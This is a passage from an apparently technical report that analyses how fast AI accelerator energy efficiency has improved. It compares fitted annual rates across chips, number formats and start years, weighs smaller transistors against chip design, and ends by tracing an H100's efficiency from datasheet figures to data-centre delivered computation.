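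Number format is probably more important. The 2023 trend uses 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) on a chip's ordinary arithmetic units, while Epoch AI quotes its leading chips in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits built to multiply matrices. FP32 is a poor measure of chips designed for AI. In that format, the most efficient chip in the 2023 study is Nvidia's L40, at 302 billion operations per joule. The H100 does 16-bit tensor arithmetic about 15 times as fast as ordinary FP32, which puts its FP32 efficiency at only about 94 billion operations per joule.

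Coroamă and colleagues calculated their 49 percent by averaging the efficiency of all the chips launched in each year, then finding the constant yearly rate that leads from the 2014 average of 36.5 billion operations per joule to the 2024 average of 2,019 billion. Because they did not fit a regression to all the years, the rate depends only on the first and last averages. If the 2014 average had been twice as high, the rate would have been 39 percent.

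Yearly averages are also noisy when companies launch few chips. The researchers had 16-bit data for only two chips for 2022, Intel's Gaudi 2 and Nvidia's L40, and that year's average dipped. They smoothed their graphs over three years to reduce the noise.

They give three reasons why their rate is much higher than the 2023 study's 26 percent: their period starts and ends later, they left out consumer graphics cards, and they used 16-bit formats. A rough calculation suggests that the format explains most of the difference. The 2023 study estimates that moving from FP32 to 16-bit tensor arithmetic makes the same chip about eight times as fast on average. Spread over the study's 13 years, an eightfold gain adds about 17 percent a year, which would raise the 26 percent rate to about 47 percent (1.26 × 1.17 ≈ 1.47).

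Coroamă and colleagues also found a rate of 26 percent a year for general-purpose servers, which matches the accelerator figure partly by coincidence. These servers run on ordinary processors (CPUs), and the SERT 2 benchmark measures their power while they run a mix of tasks at different loads. Processor work counts for 65 percent of the score, memory for 30 percent and storage for 5 percent.

### Fits with and without the jump

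The 2016 P100 was the last GPU in its Nvidia data-centre line without tensor cores, and the V100 was the first with them. Efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 75 billion operations per joule on the P100 to 417 billion on the V100, a factor of 5.6. The table shows how this jump affects a fit through the eight chips listed earlier, with 90 percent intervals from the textbook formula.

| Chips in the fit | Number of chips | Annual rate | Interval |
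|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to B200 | 6 | 40% | 19–65% |
| The same without the V100 and TPU v3 | 4 | 51% | 23–86% |
| The same without the P100 | 5 | 27% | 25–29% |
| P100 to Rubin | 8 | 30% | 18–44% |
| V100 to Rubin | 7 | 21% | 17–26% |

Leaving out the V100 and TPU v3, the first chips with matrix circuits, raises the yearly rate from 40 to 51 percent. The P100 remains at the low end, so the period still includes the jump in efficiency that came with matrix circuits, but the fit loses the two early points that showed how quickly efficiency rose and how slowly it grew afterwards. Leaving out the P100 instead removes the jump and lowers the rate from 40 to 27 percent.

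The six-chip fit shows that a small sample starting in 2016 can easily produce a rate like Epoch AI's 40 percent. The two rates match exactly, but Epoch AI's sample uses different chips, so the match doesn't prove that its sample includes the jump. The fitted line also describes the data poorly. It starts at more than twice the P100's value, runs below the next three chips, and is above the B200 by 2024. A projection along this line from 2024 would start about 26 percent too high and then apply a rate that no later generation in the table reached.

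Instead of dropping the old chips, an analyst can add a term to the equation for whether a chip has matrix circuits:

ln(efficiency) = a + b × t + c × D

D is 0 for chips without the circuits and 1 for chips with them. The slope b then measures yearly progress, and c measures the jump. Only one chip in the data lacks the circuits, so b is the same 27 percent as before, and the jump is estimated at a factor of 4.2 on top of a year's ordinary progress. More early chips would make both estimates more reliable. Because the fit separates the one-time jump from yearly progress, a forecaster can include a jump only if another such change seems likely.

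Zheng and colleagues' data show the same pattern. They report that a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Efficiency therefore rose by 82 percent a year over the first four years and 31 percent a year over the next four, so their fitted rate of 45 percent a year describes neither period well.

The published fits for accelerators include no chip later than the B200. Adding Blackwell Ultra and Rubin to the chips with matrix circuits lowers the rate from 27 to 21 percent a year, well outside the earlier interval of 25 to 29 percent. That interval was narrow because the five points happened to lie very close to a line, and it did not include uncertainty about Nvidia's future chips.

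Epoch AI's topic page *AI energy use*, which lists findings from as recently as September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year. That rate may be right for chips outside Nvidia's main line. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* includes a graph of peak performance per rated watt, which rises across all five generations of Google's training chips. But peak performance can also rise because a new chip supports a lower-precision format, so the graph is weak evidence about 16-bit efficiency.

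### Leaders, start years and dates

Following the frontier using only record-holders, meaning chips more efficient than every earlier one, hides a standstill because chips that set no record are left out. In the example, every chip from the P100 to the B200 set a record. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin did not, because neither exceeds the HGX B200's 2.25 trillion operations per joule. An analyst who kept only record-holders would therefore exclude both and still report 27 percent a year for the chips since the V100. The analyst would notice the standstill only by checking how long ago the last record was set.

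A sample of all chips can understate how much the best ones improved, because companies also sell cheap, low-power and special-purpose models, and a year with many of them can lower the average. Leading chips suit a forecast for a company that buys the newest hardware for large training runs, while a forecast for a country needs the mix of chips that customers there buy. An ordinary regression doesn't reflect that mix, because it counts a chip that sold a few thousand units as much as one that sold millions.

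The yearly rate can depend on which figure is used for the starting year. Coroamă and colleagues report that the top 16-bit efficiency grew about 25-fold between 2017 and 2024, from around 100 to 2,500 billion operations per joule. That is 58 percent a year. But the V100, which they date to December 2017, reached 417 billion. Starting from that figure and counting the same seven years gives 29 percent a year.

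Release dates have a smaller effect on long fits. Coroamă and colleagues date the V100 to December 2017, the H100 to March 2023 and the B200 to March 2024, when Nvidia announced it. With these dates, the fit from the V100 to the B200 gives 29 percent a year instead of 27.

Databases can also contain errors. When the same researchers checked the launch dates in a benchmark database for general-purpose servers, they found some servers listed as released before their processors existed. They replaced the server dates with the processors' launch dates. This makes the dates more reliable, but it places some servers earlier on the graph than customers could buy them.

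### Koomey's law

The same method has been used for longer on computers in general. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) fitted a line to computations per kilowatt-hour from 1946, the year of the early electronic computer ENIAC, to 2009. They divided each machine's computing capacity by its measured power, both at full load. The result doubled every 1.57 years, or grew 55 percent a year. For personal computers alone, it doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009. This trend is now known as Koomey's law.

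The fit includes several changes of technology. The efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years until 1958. Around 1960, when manufacturers replaced tubes with transistors, the most efficient computers on the market did about 100 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Progress then slowed for a time. The switch to tensor cores looks similar on a smaller scale, with a large jump followed by slower growth. But the 2011 data cover 63 years, so one jump affects the slope much less than it does in a fit of eight or ten years.

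Koomey and Samuel Naffziger revised the rate in a 2016 article in Electronic Design. They wrote that efficiency at full load had doubled every 1.6 years until about 2000, but only about every 2.6 years since, because shrinking transistors no longer brought the same gains. The annual gain thus fell from 54 to 31 percent. Over ten years, efficiency would rise roughly 75-fold at the earlier rate and 14-fold at the later one.

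The slowdown had lasted nine years when the 2011 data ended, but it barely affects the long-term rate. If the data were spread evenly over the 63 years, nine years at the slower rate would lengthen the fitted doubling time only from 1.60 to about 1.63 years. Fitting over a long period makes the rate less sensitive to single unusual chips, but also slower to reflect a real change. This is a reason to publish a rate for the most recent years of AI chip data alongside the long-term rate, even though the recent rate will have a wide uncertainty interval.

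Koomey and Naffziger also separated efficiency at full load from efficiency in typical use. For servers between 2009 and 2016, efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years (27 percent a year), and efficiency in typical use doubled every 1.7 years (50 percent a year). They approximated efficiency in typical use by dividing a server's peak speed by its power at 10 percent load. Most of the extra progress came from reducing the power that servers use when they have little to do, and it has to slow as this power approaches zero. The rate at full load is the better comparison for accelerators that work almost constantly, so the 50 percent figure doesn't support a similar rate for AI chips.

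Supercomputers give a similar result to the revised law. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the best efficiency in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by performance per watt, rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023. This is about 31 percent a year, though the latest rankings in that study showed no significant improvement. (Supercomputers built for AI did slightly better, with 34 percent a year from 2019 to 2025 in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).)

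Several trends that leave out the arrival of tensor cores show similar yearly gains: 26 percent for accelerators in FP32, 27 percent for servers at full load, 27 percent for the chips from the V100 to the B200, and 31 percent for computers in general since 2000. These trends are not independent, because the same few manufacturers make most of these chips and all benefited from the same transistor improvements. Even so, because the trends agree, a rate in the high twenties describes ordinary progress up to 2024 better than 40 or 49 percent does.

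### Which choices give less than 25 percent

The most defensible way to get a fitted rate below 25 percent is to use only 16-bit arithmetic, start with the V100 and include the chips of 2025 and 2026. This gives 21 percent, or 22 percent without Blackwell Ultra. The result depends partly on Rubin's assumed power. If Rubin drew 1,400 watts instead of 1,800, the seven-chip rate would be 23 percent, and it would reach 25 percent only if Rubin drew as little as about 1,000 watts. The choice of number format matters more, because this rate leaves out Nvidia's gains in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

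A forecaster can also take a value from the lower part of a published interval. The 2023 interval for FP32 starts at 23 percent, so 23 or 24 percent would be a cautious reading of that study. Applying that rate to AI assumes that progress on ordinary arithmetic units is a good guide to progress on tensor cores. That assumption holds for the chips from the V100 to the B200, but not for the jump before them.

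FP32 gives much lower rates if the sample contains only Nvidia's large data-centre chips. The P100, which does FP32 arithmetic at half its 16-bit speed, manages about 37 billion FP32 operations per joule, and the H100 manages roughly 94 billion. That is a gain of 16 percent a year over six years, while 16-bit efficiency rose by 60 percent a year between the same two chips. The FP32 rate is correct but of little use for AI, because designers concentrated most of the improvement in the formats that AI developers had started to use.

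Fitting only the chips since late 2024 would give a 16-bit rate of around zero, but three chips from one company over two years are too few to establish a trend.

None of the fits through AI chips in 16-bit formats supports a rate of 5 or 10 percent. If efficiency had grown by 10 percent a year from the V100, a chip of late 2024 would do 0.84 trillion operations per joule, barely more than the A100 did in 2020. The B200 does 2.25 trillion. A forecaster who assumes 5 or 10 percent for new chips is therefore predicting a slowdown, and needs a reason for it based on how chips are made and designed.

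## Separating smaller transistors from better chip design

Smaller transistors have probably made AI chips 9 to 17 percent more energy-efficient each year over the past decade, and better design explains the rest of the measured gains. A forecaster who expects either to slow needs to know how much each has contributed. Much of the apparent conflict between published accounts comes from differences in what researchers measured and over which years. For example, Nvidia's chief scientist credits smaller transistors with a factor of only 2.5 in a roughly thousandfold gain, while other researchers call them the main driver.

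### Switching energy and the end of Dennard scaling

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each on-off cycle charges and discharges a small capacitance, which is the capacity of the transistor and its wiring to hold electric charge. The energy this takes is roughly

E = C × V²

where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate a capacitance of about 64 attofarads for one of today's most advanced transistors. At 0.7 volts that gives 31 attojoules per switch, at the low end of their range of 30 to 50. An attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule (pJ), which is itself a trillionth of a joule. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes thousands of switching events plus the wiring between them,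 so the same researchers put the energy of this step at 0.1 to 5 pJ.

Voltage matters more than capacitance because it is squared, but transistors also switch more slowly at a lower voltage. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the example of an experimental Nvidia chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. By the formula, an operation takes 5.2 times as much energy at the highest voltage as at the lowest, but at the lowest the clock runs at 152 megahertz instead of 1,760, almost 12 times slower. The chip's designers reported efficiencies from 17 to 95.6 trillion operations per joule, a 5.6-fold range that fits the formula well if it covers the same voltages.

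For about three decades, manufacturers lowered capacitance and voltage together. The method goes back to a 1974 paper that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard wrote with colleagues, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by a factor k, capacitance also falls by k, so the energy per switch falls by k³. Each transistor can switch k times as fast, and k² times as many fit in the same area. The chip's power per unit of area is then unchanged:

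(1/k³ energy per switch) × (k switches per second) × (k² transistors) = 1

A typical step was k = 1.4, which halves a transistor's area and cuts its switching energy by a factor of 2.7. With a new node every two years, that alone would raise efficiency by 66 percent a year.

In the mid-2000s, voltage nearly stopped falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage rises steeply if designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. If they lower only the supply voltage, the transistor becomes too slow. As a result, chips' total power rose until it reached the limits of cooling, according to lecture slides from UC Santa Cruz (2019).

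If voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor saves energy only by reducing its capacitance. The same shrink of k = 1.4 then cuts energy per switch by 29 percent instead of 64 percent. Efficiency therefore rises by 18 percent a year with a new node every two years, or 12 percent a year with one every three.

Power per unit of area also rises with each node now, because the number of transistors grows faster than the energy per switch falls. Designers can run the chip more slowly, leave part of it idle, or let it draw more power. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, estimate how much a power limit reduces performance. In their model, a large 5 nm chip of 800 square millimetres could do about 1,000 times as many operations per second as a small 45 nm chip. Under a limit of 800 watts, it could do only about 300 times as many.

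### What a new node still saves

Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips, usually advertise how much power a new node saves at the same speed. TSMC has advertised savings of about 25 to 30 percent for the steps from 5 nm to 3 nm and from 3 nm to 2 nm, which came roughly three years apart. A 30 percent cut in power raises efficiency by a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43, or 12.6 percent a year over three years. The table repeats this calculation for other cuts and intervals, since later nodes may save less power or take longer to arrive.

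| Power cut at equal speed | Efficiency gain per node | New node every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.18 times | 8.5% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 11.8% | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 15.5% | 10.1% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 19.5% | 12.6% | 9.3% |

Foundries also advertise a gain in speed at equal power. A chip can't have both gains in full, so a forecaster who multiplied the two figures would count the same improvement twice.

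*Defying Moore*, a study of whether AI chips need the newest nodes, gives estimates for a longer series of nodes. All values are relative to 12 nm, and delay is the time a circuit takes to switch.

| Node | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 5 nm | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 3 nm | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

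Power falls by 30 percent from 7 nm to 5 nm, in line with the foundries' usual figures. It doesn't fall from 5 nm to 3 nm, though delay falls by 12 percent. The most likely explanation is that these estimates count the 3 nm node's improvement as extra speed instead of lower power, so they don't prove that the node saves no energy.

Moving a circuit from 12 nm to 3 nm cuts its area to about a seventh but its power only to 43 percent. A chip of the same size, filled with these smaller circuits, would therefore draw about three times as much power. This rise in power density, which reflects the end of Dennard scaling, is one reason the rated power of Nvidia's chips has risen from 300 watts to well over 1,000 since 2017.

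A whole chip's efficiency also improves less than that of its arithmetic circuits, because memory cells and wires shrink less than logic transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues cite estimates that wires account for up to about half of a modern chip's energy use. If wires used half the energy and a new node cut the transistors' energy by 30 percent without changing that of the wires, the total would fall by 15 percent. With a new node every three years, efficiency would rise by 5.6 percent a year. This case is pessimistic, since wires become shorter when circuits shrink, but it is one of the few ways to arrive at a rate near 5 percent that has a physical basis.

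Real programs dilute the gain in speed even more. *Defying Moore* models a chip of about 800 square millimetres that moves from 12 nm to 3 nm with no change in architecture. Its arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, since more units fit on the chip and each runs faster. But memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the node, so work that waits for memory doesn't speed up. The researchers assume that a language model spends 64 percent of its running time on arithmetic, 26 percent on memory bandwidth and 10 percent on short delays, which improve about 2.6-fold:

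1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

Three node generations therefore make the model run only 2.9 times as fast. The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is 1.45-fold. The researchers tested the method on Nvidia's V100 and A100, for which it predicted a 2.3-fold speedup on the language model BERT, and they measured a 2.1-fold speedup. Their result concerns speed, not energy, but a better node similarly reduces the energy used for arithmetic while leaving much of the energy used to fetch data in place.

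### Energy per operation and how design reduces it

Dally's slides list what individual operations cost on a 45 nm chip, mostly from figures that the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 |
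| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs | 30 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small memory nearby on the chip | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from a large memory on the chip | 50 |
| Reading 32 bits from separate memory chips (DRAM) | 640 |

Current chips use less energy for all of these, but the ratios still explain most design choices. At 45 nm, the arithmetic alone for a 16-bit multiplication followed by an addition took 1.5 pJ. Based on its rated figures, the H100 uses 1.4 pJ for the same two operations, including the energy used by the rest of the chip.

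**Matrix instructions.** An instruction tells a chip what to do next, and the chip spends about 30 pJ on fetching it, decoding it and collecting its inputs. If the instruction does only one 16-bit multiplication and addition, the chip uses 31.5 pJ to do 1.5 pJ of useful work. A matrix instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers at once, which takes 110 pJ of arithmetic for the same 30 pJ of overhead. With single instructions, that much arithmetic would need about 73 of them and 2,310 pJ in total. The matrix instruction needs 140 pJ, about 16 times less. (Dally lists the overhead as 2,000 percent for the single instruction and 22 percent for the matrix instruction. The first is relative to the arithmetic and the second appears to be a share of the total; relative to the arithmetic, it would be 27 percent.)

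The measured gain was smaller. The V100 was 5.6 times as efficient as the P100 at 16-bit operations. By the power estimates above, the move from 16 nm to 12 nm accounts for a factor of about 1.3, which leaves 4.3 for design. The P100 already did 16-bit operations in pairs, so it had less overhead to remove. Both chips also use energy for memory and other functions that matrix instructions don't change.

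This gain can't be repeated on the same scale. Once overhead is down to a fifth of the total, removing all of it would raise efficiency by only another 27 percent.

**Lower-precision formats.** To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 15.5 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, close to the predicted 16. The energy needed to add, move and store numbers grows only in proportion to the number of bits, so halving the bits has usually only doubled a whole chip's efficiency, not quadrupled it.

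Nvidia's chips support structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights in a neural network must be zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions, selects the matching inputs and skips half of the multiplications. Each remaining multiplication uses no less energy. The doubled throughput on datasheets comes from counting the skipped multiplications as done.

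A chip design can save energy by moving data shorter distances. Reading 32 bits from DRAM takes 640 pJ, or 320 pJ for each 16-bit value. If the chip uses that value for only one multiplication and addition, the read takes more than 200 times as much energy as the arithmetic. If it keeps the value in a small memory nearby and uses it 200 times, the DRAM energy per operation falls to about that of the arithmetic. Large matrix multiplications allow such reuse, but a language model that writes text for one user at a time uses each weight only once per token.

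Designers can also move memory closer to the processor. In high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers stack memory chips and place them next to the processor, so data travels millimetres instead of the centimetres usual on graphics cards, according to Coroamă and colleagues. AMD asked its suppliers for such memory after predicting in 2008 that conventional memory would eventually use too much of a graphics card's power.

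Experts disagree about how much of AI's energy now goes to moving data. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Vivienne Sze of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that data movement dominates AI's energy use. Dally said there that most of the energy goes to computation, now that links between chips have become more efficient. Both can be right for different workloads, because the share depends on how often a chip reuses its data, and Dally was discussing clusters of closely connected chips.

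### Dally's split of Nvidia's thousandfold gain

The best-known estimate of how much the manufacturing process and chip design each contributed comes from Dally's 2023 talk. It compares Nvidia's 2012 K20X, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion, and splits the gain into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

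| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Process (28 nm to 5 nm, then 4 nm) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip area | – | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Actual gain in peak speed | 1,015 | 5,076 |

The factors multiply to almost exactly the right totals. A 2.5-fold process gain over 11 years is 8.7 percent a year, and a threefold gain over 12 years is 9.6 percent. By comparison, Liang (2025) estimates in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* that smaller transistors used to increase processor performance about 100-fold per decade.

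Most of the factors are rough estimates, which Dally marks with a "~". The factor of 16 for number formats matches the square rule for a move from 32 bits to 8. But for the next step, from 8 bits to 4, Dally adds only a factor of two, where the rule would give four. The factor of 12.5 for instructions is plausible given the 16-fold saving calculated from the energies of single and matrix instructions. The factor for sparsity is exact but applies only to suitable models, and without it the H100's gain is about 500-fold.

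A bigger problem for estimating an efficiency rate is that the split describes performance per chip, not per watt. The B200 does about 5,000 times as many operations per second as the K20X, but Dally puts its efficiency gain at 1,250-fold, so it must draw about four times as much power. The slides don't break down the efficiency gain by source.

The per-chip factors can't be carried over directly to efficiency either. Formats, instructions and sparsity multiply to 800, which would leave a factor of only 1.6 out of the total 1,250 for process, or 3.8 percent a year. That is hard to believe, since the power estimates in *Defying Moore* give a threefold gain for the steps from 16 nm to 5 nm alone. More likely, some of the design factors are smaller per watt than per chip. For instance, if each halving of the bits only doubles efficiency, the move from 32 bits to 4 is worth a factor of 8 instead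 of 32. Process and instructions together would then have to account for a factor of 78 (44 percent a year over 12 years) instead of 20 (28 percent a year).

Summaries of the talks have blurred this distinction. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the 2023 talk, correctly describes the thousandfold gain as a performance gain. The National Academies, however, report Dally as saying that gains in both energy efficiency and performance came from number formats, not from smaller transistors. In his slides for that workshop, Dally attributes a factor of three to process. Someone who read only the proceedings could conclude that process no longer matters and that efficiency will keep rising even if transistors stop improving.

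Dally also told the workshop that the gains from formats and complex instructions are "largely mined out" and that the next gains will come from sparsity. Formats and complex instructions together account for a factor of 200 in the first thousandfold gain, so someone who accepts the split has less reason to expect similar gains in the future than the size of the total suggests.

### The case for smaller transistors

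Coroamă and colleagues, who found the 49 percent rate for accelerators, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their summary. They call miniaturisation the main driver of efficiency in every type of hardware, followed by better memory, but say new architectures also played a key role in AI chips. Later they write that adding tensor cores was "arguably" the most important driver for GPUs.

These are judgements based on literature and interviews, and the researchers don't calculate how much of the gain comes from each driver. Their own data support the second statement at least for the largest single step, from the P100 to the V100, because most of that gain came from tensor cores. They also excluded changes of number format, the largest factor in Dally's split, and estimate that including them would have made the performance gains about ten times as large.

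Coroamă and colleagues subjectively rate the potential gains from further miniaturisation up to 2030 at 4 out of 5 points, higher than any other driver. They write that the technology is mature enough to continue at 26 percent a year. But that is the rate at which whole general-purpose servers improved, partly because of better memory, more efficient processor designs and lower power at partial load, so it overestimates what smaller transistors contribute on their own.

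Fuchs and Wentzlaff offer a stronger argument because they measure the contribution of transistors directly. From the datasheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs, they built a model that predicts how a chip's speed and efficiency should improve from its physical properties alone: its node, area or transistor count, clock frequency and power limit. They then divide the actual gain by the predicted one:

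design return = actual gain / gain predicted from the chip's physical properties

A design return of 1 means that a newer chip is better only because it has more and better transistors. In the paper's five examples of GPUs running video games from 2011 to 2017, frames per joule rose 4.7- to 7.5-fold, but the design return was only 0.99 to 1.47. More and smaller transistors therefore explain a 3.7- to 5.3-fold gain, or 24 to 32 percent a year, while design added at most about 7 percent a year. Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal architecture had about the same design return as its 65 nm Tesla architecture from several generations earlier.

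Chips for mining bitcoin show the same pattern. Their performance per unit of area rose 510-fold from 2012 to 2016, with better transistors accounting for a factor of 307 and design for a factor of 1.7. Mining repeats one fixed calculation, so a good circuit leaves little room for improvement, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today. Graphics chips have a different limitation, because designers mostly added more parallel units, which takes more transistors.

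Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied research designs on 28 nm and 20 nm field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The designs ran two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Energy efficiency improved 14-fold for AlexNet and 7-fold for VGG-16 in a few years, with design returns of up to about 6. The researchers expected these returns to level off as the field matured. They also found that moving to a new kind of chip, such as from FPGAs to purpose-built miners, brings one large gain in design return and little afterwards. Tensor cores fit this pattern, since the 2017 jump has not recurred in 16-bit formats.

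### Why the accounts disagree

The table compares estimates of how much process improvements alone have contributed. The row for the V100 and H100 combines the power figures for 12 nm and 5 nm in *Defying Moore* with the two chips' release dates.

| Basis of the estimate | Measure | Period | Process gain | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's split, K20X to H100 | peak speed per chip | 2012–2023 | 2.5 times | 9% |
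| Dally's split, K20X to B200 | peak speed per chip | 2012–2024 | 3 times | 10% |
| 30 percent power cut every three years | power at equal speed | recent nodes | 1.43 times per node | 13% |
| *Defying Moore*, V100 to H100 | relative power | 2017–2022 | 2.3 times | 17% |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff, five games | frames per joule | 2011–2017 | 3.7 to 5.3 times | 24–32% |

Dally and the other researchers disagree mostly because they use different measures. On a logarithmic scale, process accounts for only 13 percent of Dally's thousandfold gain. A fixed-format comparison leaves out number formats and sparsity, which reduces the total gain to 31-fold and doubles the share of process to 27 percent. Treating matrix instructions as a one-time jump as well leaves process as the only remaining factor. The same chips could therefore fit both the claim that design did nearly everything and the claim that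 smaller transistors drive steady progress.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's game data also cover an earlier period, starting when GPUs were still on a 40 nm node and ending in 2017, just as Nvidia introduced tensor cores. The steps from 40 nm to 16 nm saved more energy per year than recent ones. The study's 24 to 32 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what process improvements will contribute now, even though it is the most carefully measured figure in the table.

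The sources also define a process gain differently. Fuchs and Wentzlaff count everything a chip gains from having more transistors as physical progress, including the gains from additional arithmetic units that designers build with them. *Defying Moore*'s power figures describe the same circuit on a smaller node. Dally doesn't define the process factor. Dally's factor for 28 nm to 5 nm is probably a low estimate, because it is lower than the *Defying Moore* figure for 16 nm to 5 nm, which covers fewer nodes.

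For a fixed 16-bit format, efficiency rose 3.4-fold from the V100 to the H100, or 26 percent a year. If lower power from the smaller node explains a factor of 2.3, or about 17 percent a year, design explains the remaining factor of 1.5, or about 7 percent a year. If process instead contributed 9 percent a year, which is Dally's figure, design would have contributed about 16 percent.

The balance between process and design probably shifted from the H100 to the B200, which use closely related nodes. Dally's process factor rises 1.2-fold, from 2.5 to 3, while 16-bit efficiency rose 1.59-fold. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for design and for the use of two large pieces of silicon instead of one. Blackwell Ultra, which has the same process and transistor count as the B200, improved efficiency in 4-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit. Better design can therefore raise efficiency without a new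 node, though not in every format.

If design gains in 16-bit formats stayed at zero and new nodes kept saving 25 to 30 percent of power every three years, 16-bit efficiency would grow by 10 to 13 percent a year. This is a coherent argument for a rate well below the historical trend. It doesn't apply to a forecast that assumes customers will move to lower-precision formats, because most of the recent design gains are in those formats.

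### Why process and design gains overlap

No method can completely separate the gains from smaller transistors and better chip design, because the value of one improvement depends on which others a chip already has. Dally's energy figures show this even for two design changes on the same 45 nm node. A 32-bit multiplication and addition uses 34.6 pJ, of which 4.6 pJ is arithmetic and 30 pJ is overhead. Multiplying 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a 32-bit total takes only 0.3 pJ of arithmetic. If designers switch to this format first, the overhead remains and the total falls to 30.3 pJ, so efficiency rises by only 14 percent. If they first introduce matrix instructions, which cut the overhead to about a fifth of the arithmetic energy, the same change of format raises efficiency by a factor of 15.

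| Order of the changes | Credit to formats | Credit to matrix instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats first | 1.1 times | 85 times | 97 times |
| Matrix instructions first | 15 times | 6.3 times | 97 times |

Dally's split of 16 for formats and 12.5 for instructions is one of many defensible ways to divide the credit for the same total.

The same problem affects process and design. Suppose half of a chip's energy goes to arithmetic and half to moving data. A new node halves the energy for arithmetic, and a better layout halves the energy for moving data. Whichever change comes first cuts total energy by a quarter, which improves efficiency by a factor of 1.33. The other is then credited with a factor of 1.5, because it halves a larger share of the remaining energy.

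Designers also decide how to use what a node provides. With more transistors in the same area, they can afford to build twice as many arithmetic units and run each at half the speed. The chip does the same work per second, but its units can run at a lower voltage and use less energy per operation. This saving depends on both the denser node, without which the extra units would cost too much, and the designers' choice not to run the chip faster and hotter instead. Fuchs and Wentzlaff observed that the first architecture on a new node usually had a lower design return than its predecessor, and that returns improved as later architectures made better use of the node. Part of what looks like design progress is therefore a delayed benefit of the new node.

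An efficiency trend fitted to real chips already includes the gains from both smaller transistors and better design. Adding 10 percent for smaller transistors to the 27 percent a year for the V100 to the B200 would therefore count those transistors twice. A forecaster who builds a rate from its parts should instead multiply the yearly factors, so that 17 percent from process and 7 percent from design make 1.17 × 1.07 = 1.25, or 25 percent a year. Both rates must also come from the same breakdown of the total gain. Pairing the 17 percent from *Defying Moore* with the 16 percent for design that follows from Dally's lower process figure would give 36 percent, which is more than these chips achieved.

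## From one chip to a running data centre

An H100 does 1.4 trillion operations per joule according to its datasheet, but only about 0.3 trillion per joule of grid electricity when it trains a large model. The figure is lower because the rest of the server, the network and the cooling also use power, and because the chip runs well below its peak speed. If these losses stay in the same proportion each year, they don't change the annual rate of improvement. They justify forecasting a lower rate only if there is a reason to expect that proportion to grow.

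### What one H100 delivers

The computation that a data centre gets from each joule of grid electricity is

delivered efficiency = (peak speed × utilisation) / (average power of chip, server and network × PUE)

The table adds these links one at a time for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic.

| What the figure includes | Watts per chip | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per joule |
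|---|---|---|---|
| Chip at rated power | 700 | 990 | 1.41 |
| Whole server at rated power | 1,275 | 990 | 0.78 |
| Server and cluster network | 1,500 | 990 | 0.66 |
| The same with a PUE of 1.145 | 1,718 | 990 | 0.58 |
| Training at 40% of peak speed and 76% of rated power | 1,305 | 396 | 0.30 |

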